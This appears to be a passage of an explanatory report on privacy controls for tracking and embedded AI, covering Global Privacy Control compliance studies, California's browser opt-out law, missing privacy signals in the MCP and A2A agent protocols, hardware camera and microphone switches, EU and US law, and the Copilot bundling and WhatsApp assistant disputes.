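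Competition authorities objected to how Apple designed the choice. France's authority fined the company €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but pointed out that users could refuse tracking in one step and often had to agree twice, in Apple's prompt and in the app's own consent notice. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million that December for similar reasons. A simple prompt saves users effort, but the company that writes it has a lot of influence over how they answer.

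### One refusal for every website

A prompt in each app still means many decisions. Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets people refuse once for every website they visit. It works like this:

1. The user turns on a browser setting or installs an extension.
2. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends, and sets a value that programs on the page can read.
3. The website treats this as a request not to sell or share the person's data.
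4. The website tells the advertising companies on the page, usually with a short code called a consent string.
5. Those companies stop using the data for their own purposes.

With Global Privacy Control (GPC), the user only has to turn the setting on. In a survey reported in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck et al., 2023), 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on, and 81% correctly understood what it does.

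An earlier signal, Do Not Track, was just as simple. Every major browser adopted it after researchers proposed it in 2009, but most websites ignored it. *SoK* (2025), an overview of research on web tracking, explains that the signal never had legal force.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) succeeded where Do Not Track failed because California's privacy law gives people a right to opt out of the sale of their data, and the state's regulations make the signal a valid way to use that right. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring GPC signals. Colorado and Connecticut have also taken enforcement action.

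### Do websites obey the signal?

Roughly half of the websites that researchers can check record the opt-out. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 websites automatically. Only about a third of those that appeared to sell or share data used any of the four codes that show an outsider whether a visitor has opted out. The researchers counted a website as compliant if all the codes it used recorded the opt-out.

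Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, examined 7,896 popular websites from computers in California and checked two of the advertising industry's codes separately:

| Date | Websites with a code to check | Share that recorded the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |
| August 2025, older code | 1,310 | 47% |
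| August 2025, newer code | 1,092 | 47% |

The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the last rows don't prove that compliance improved. But an earlier measurement of the newer code alone, in April 2024, found only 15% compliance.

A website can record a user's refusal and still let advertisers collect data. Aziz and Wilson opted out in three ways: using GPC, the websites' own consent tools, and consent strings they supplied directly. They looked for tracking pixels, which are invisible images that send another company a record of the visit. Depending on the method, 5% to 7% of websites stopped loading these pixels, 57% to 64% loaded fewer, and 29% to 38% loaded the same number or more.

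This is partly because websites often don't pass the refusal on. In the first round of visits, 83% of the advertising companies that the websites contacted never received either code. The law allows a company to keep receiving data if it works only for the website under a suitable contract, but those contracts are private, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the remaining pixels were illegal. Advertising also changes between visits, which may explain some of the increases and decreases.

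In other measurements too, the GPC signal reduced tracking but didn't stop it. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that GPC reduced one stubborn type of tracking cookie by 30% on average, and that also rejecting the consent banners could remove a further 32% on later visits. Aziz and Wilson concluded that in 2025, Californians got the best results by opting out through each website's consent tool, which takes more skill and work than using GPC.

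Since January 2026, California has at least required websites to confirm that they have applied the opt-out. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many consent banners do this in a very confusing way. People who turned on GPC to avoid banners may therefore still see one about the opt-out.

### Browsers from 2027, but not yet apps

From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. According to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025), the setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure". Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already supported one such signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), but users of some other browsers had to find and install an extension to send it.

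The act doesn't require the signal to be on by default, so people still have to know about it. It also doesn't make browser companies responsible for websites that ignore the signal. Mondaq's *California Governor Newsom signs browser opt out signal bill* describes how the law protects companies from liability if their browsers comply. The law should raise the share of people who can send a refusal, without directly raising the share of websites that obey it.

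*Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* tested the signal outside the browser, with 1,811 apps, and found it largely ineffective, although the researchers estimated that 62% to 81% of the apps had to respect Californians' right to opt out. Even when the researchers also disabled the apps' access to the phone's advertising identifier, one advertising network's records still listed the user as opted in for 338 apps and opted out for only 26.

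GPC has no explicit legal status in the European Union, though a website could treat it as a refusal of consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept automatic signals of people's choices, which would replace some consent banners with a browser setting.

### Why the signal doesn't reach AI agents

A browser can attach GPC to everything it sends because all of a person's web traffic passes through it. An AI agent may pass a task on to other agents and tools, and if any of them fails to forward the signal, the next one won't receive the user's refusal.

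The standards for these exchanges include no way to communicate a refusal. The most common are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Kochar and colleagues found that 16 of the 22 companies they audited used MCP in their own products and five used A2A, but neither protocol has a field for privacy preferences. GPC is also too narrow for agents because it covers the sale and sharing of data, not whether an agent may start a task by itself or stay active after finishing one.

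The researchers built eight prototypes to show how a signal could travel further. They attached it to each message in a general-purpose field that both protocols already have. In the first prototype, a user asks for help planning a five-day trip to Japan. The main agent sends the request and the signal to a search agent, which passes both to a search tool. The results then go to another agent, which writes the itinerary. The server that runs the tools reads the signal and therefore does not save the trip to the user's profile.

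These are the prototypes that add most to the examples in earlier sections:

| Task | Without a preference | With privacy preferences on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip to Japan | Reads the user's history and saves the trip to a profile | Does neither |
| Explain a blood pressure reading | Sends the conversation to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform | Sends it to none of them |
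| Polish an email about a pay rise | Keeps the draft, what it infers about the user, and a record of edits, including a deleted sentence about treatment costs | Keeps none of these |
| Recommend restaurants in a second conversation | Recalls the user's diet and budget from the first | Discards the first conversation |
| Book a weekend trip | Takes four of six actions without asking | Asks before any action the user hasn't allowed |

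The itinerary, the medical answer and the email are the same with or without the preferences. In the restaurant example, however, a vegetarian on a tight budget has to mention their diet and budget again without the preferences.

The prototypes show that a signal can get through a chain of agents, but the researchers wrote the software at both ends. A company that doesn't recognise their custom field can ignore it, and no law specifically requires companies to check that field for a signal. GPC's history suggests that a technical standard for agents would need such a law, and that even then many recipients wouldn't comply at first.

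### Switches that software can't override

A shutter over a camera works without anyone's cooperation. It blocks the light, so neither an AI feature nor a hacker can capture images through it, and the owner can check it by looking. It doesn't stop the microphone from recording or a feature from reading messages.

Sound gets through most covers, so microphones need a switch instead. Some switches cut the electrical connection, while others only change a software setting. Amazon says the button on its Echo speakers electronically disconnects the microphones, and recent MacBooks disconnect the microphone when the lid is closed. An owner can't tell from the outside whether a switch disconnects the microphone or only changes a setting and turns on a red light.

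Indicator lights give a weaker guarantee. In 2014, Brocker and Checkoway showed that software could turn on the camera in some older MacBooks without turning on its light. People also miss lights that work. In a 2015 study by Portnoff and colleagues, 45% of participants noticed the camera light while working on the computer, and only 5% noticed it while doing a task on paper in front of the screen.

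People don't always use or trust a physical button. In a 2018 study, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people who had chosen not to buy one. Owners rarely used the privacy controls, which didn't fit the way they used the speakers. Someone who mutes a speaker has to walk over and unmute it before giving a command, which removes most of the convenience of a voice assistant. Some people who were worried unplugged the speaker.

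In 2020, Ahmad and colleagues interviewed people about devices that belonged to someone else. Visitors often couldn't tell whether a device was recording, and the researchers recommended controls whose state anyone in the room can see and understand. A camera shutter meets this standard well, but a microphone button meets it only if people trust its indicator light.

### What the law requires of device makers

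The EU has the strictest general rules on defaults. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "data protection by default", which means an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose unless the user chooses otherwise. If the organisation relies on consent, the user has to take a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box isn't enough. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

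These duties leave two large gaps for embedded AI. First, they apply to organisations that decide how to use personal data, not to manufacturers as such, so a feature that works entirely on the phone and sends nothing to the company may fall outside them. Second, consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. In May 2025, a German court refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, although Meta offered them only an opt-out. The court provisionally accepted another of these grounds, that Meta had a "legitimate interest" in the training.

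Strict rules don't guarantee a large effect. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the GDPR took effect and found limited change in third-party tracking.

The EU's Digital Markets Act deals more directly with control over software. It applies to designated services of the largest technology companies, called gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must let people easily uninstall apps, unless one is essential to the device and no other company could supply it separately. They must also make it easy to change defaults that steer people towards their own services, and in some cases show a list of alternatives at first use. After Apple introduced such a list for browsers in March 2024, Brave reported that its daily installations on iPhones in the EU rose from about 8,000 to 11,000.

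A chatbot app clearly counts as software that people can uninstall. It is less clear how the rule applies to a writing assistant that is part of the keyboard or the operating system. A company that builds AI more deeply into its system may therefore have a better argument for not letting people remove it.

US law mostly gives owners permission to change the software on their devices rather than help with doing so. A federal copyright law prohibits breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The current ones, which run until October 2027, cover phones, smart televisions and voice assistant devices. The phone exemption allows owners to break a lock to run other apps or remove software, but it doesn't require manufacturers to provide a way to unlock the device. An owner therefore still faces all the technical barriers to replacing its software.

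### Copilot's price and Meta AI's rivals

Two recent disputes about bundled AI arose under consumer and competition law. In October 2024, Microsoft started adding Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions in Australia and raising their price. *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the Personal plan went from 109 to 159 Australian dollars a year and the Family plan from 139 to 179.

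The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft a year later, alleging in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that the company told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, appeared only if customers started to cancel. If the allegation is correct, refusing the AI took no technical skill, but people had to take a step that seemed to lead to losing the product.

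Microsoft apologised and offered refunds within days or weeks of the lawsuit, iTnews reports in *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. Britain's competition regulator opened its own investigation in July, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The European case is about which assistants people can use in WhatsApp. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the system that connects businesses to the app, which left only Meta AI. In March 2026, Meta let them return for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent, at first sight, to the ban.

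On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and to keep it until the investigation ends. The order can last up to three years. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and announced an appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It objected that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that other businesses pay for. The Commission has since published the full text of the order, but by early December there were no reports of a final decision in the investigation or a court ruling on the appeal.

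The order makes it easier to replace Meta AI, since people can message another assistant in an app they already know. It doesn't require Meta to let anyone remove Meta AI from WhatsApp. Competition law protects a choice between suppliers, which does little for someone who wants no assistant.

### Should control depend on individual choice?

Supporters of opt-in want AI features to stay off until the user asks for them. Kochar and colleagues take this position and object in particular to companies that turn features on through software updates. A good argument for opt-in is that companies that want people to use a feature will make the "on" switch easy to find and explain what it does. They have much less reason to do this for the "off" switch.

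Companies that build AI into devices can reply that most people, especially those with little technical skill, benefit from features they would never have looked for. Few of these less skilled users would have turned on a spam filter, and making scam warnings opt-in could leave the most vulnerable users without protection. The argument is convincing for features that run on the device and are easy to turn off, but much weaker for a feature that sends private messages to a server, because turning it off can't retrieve messages already sent.

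Other scholars think both sides expect too much of individuals. In 2013, the law professor Daniel Solove criticised what he called "privacy self-management" because a person can't judge the practices of hundreds of companies one at a time, and some harms appear only when someone combines data from many of them. Better prompts and switches don't solve these problems, even if everyone can use them.

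The alternative is to limit what companies may do with data, whatever the user clicks. Many privacy laws already require companies to collect only what they need, but companies can define that need as broadly as "improving services". Kochar and colleagues propose defining it by the task the user requested. An agent that books a restaurant could use the user's name and the reservation time, but couldn't keep them for advertising. Any exception would require proof that the user had understood the important terms.

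It isn't always obvious what a task requires. The agent in Yan's experiment read bank transactions to help with a travel budget, which some would consider necessary and others intrusive. A test of understanding could also exclude the people simpler controls are meant to help. And a regulator would have to check what companies do on their own servers, which is much harder than checking whether a website has recorded a browser signal.

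Limits on data use are better than switches for preventing uses that have nothing to do with the user's request, such as sending a medical question to an advertiser. Very few people would knowingly agree to that, and nobody should need to find a switch to prevent it. But some people want their phone to summarise their messages and others don't, so a regulator can't decide for everyone, and users still need a switch they can find.
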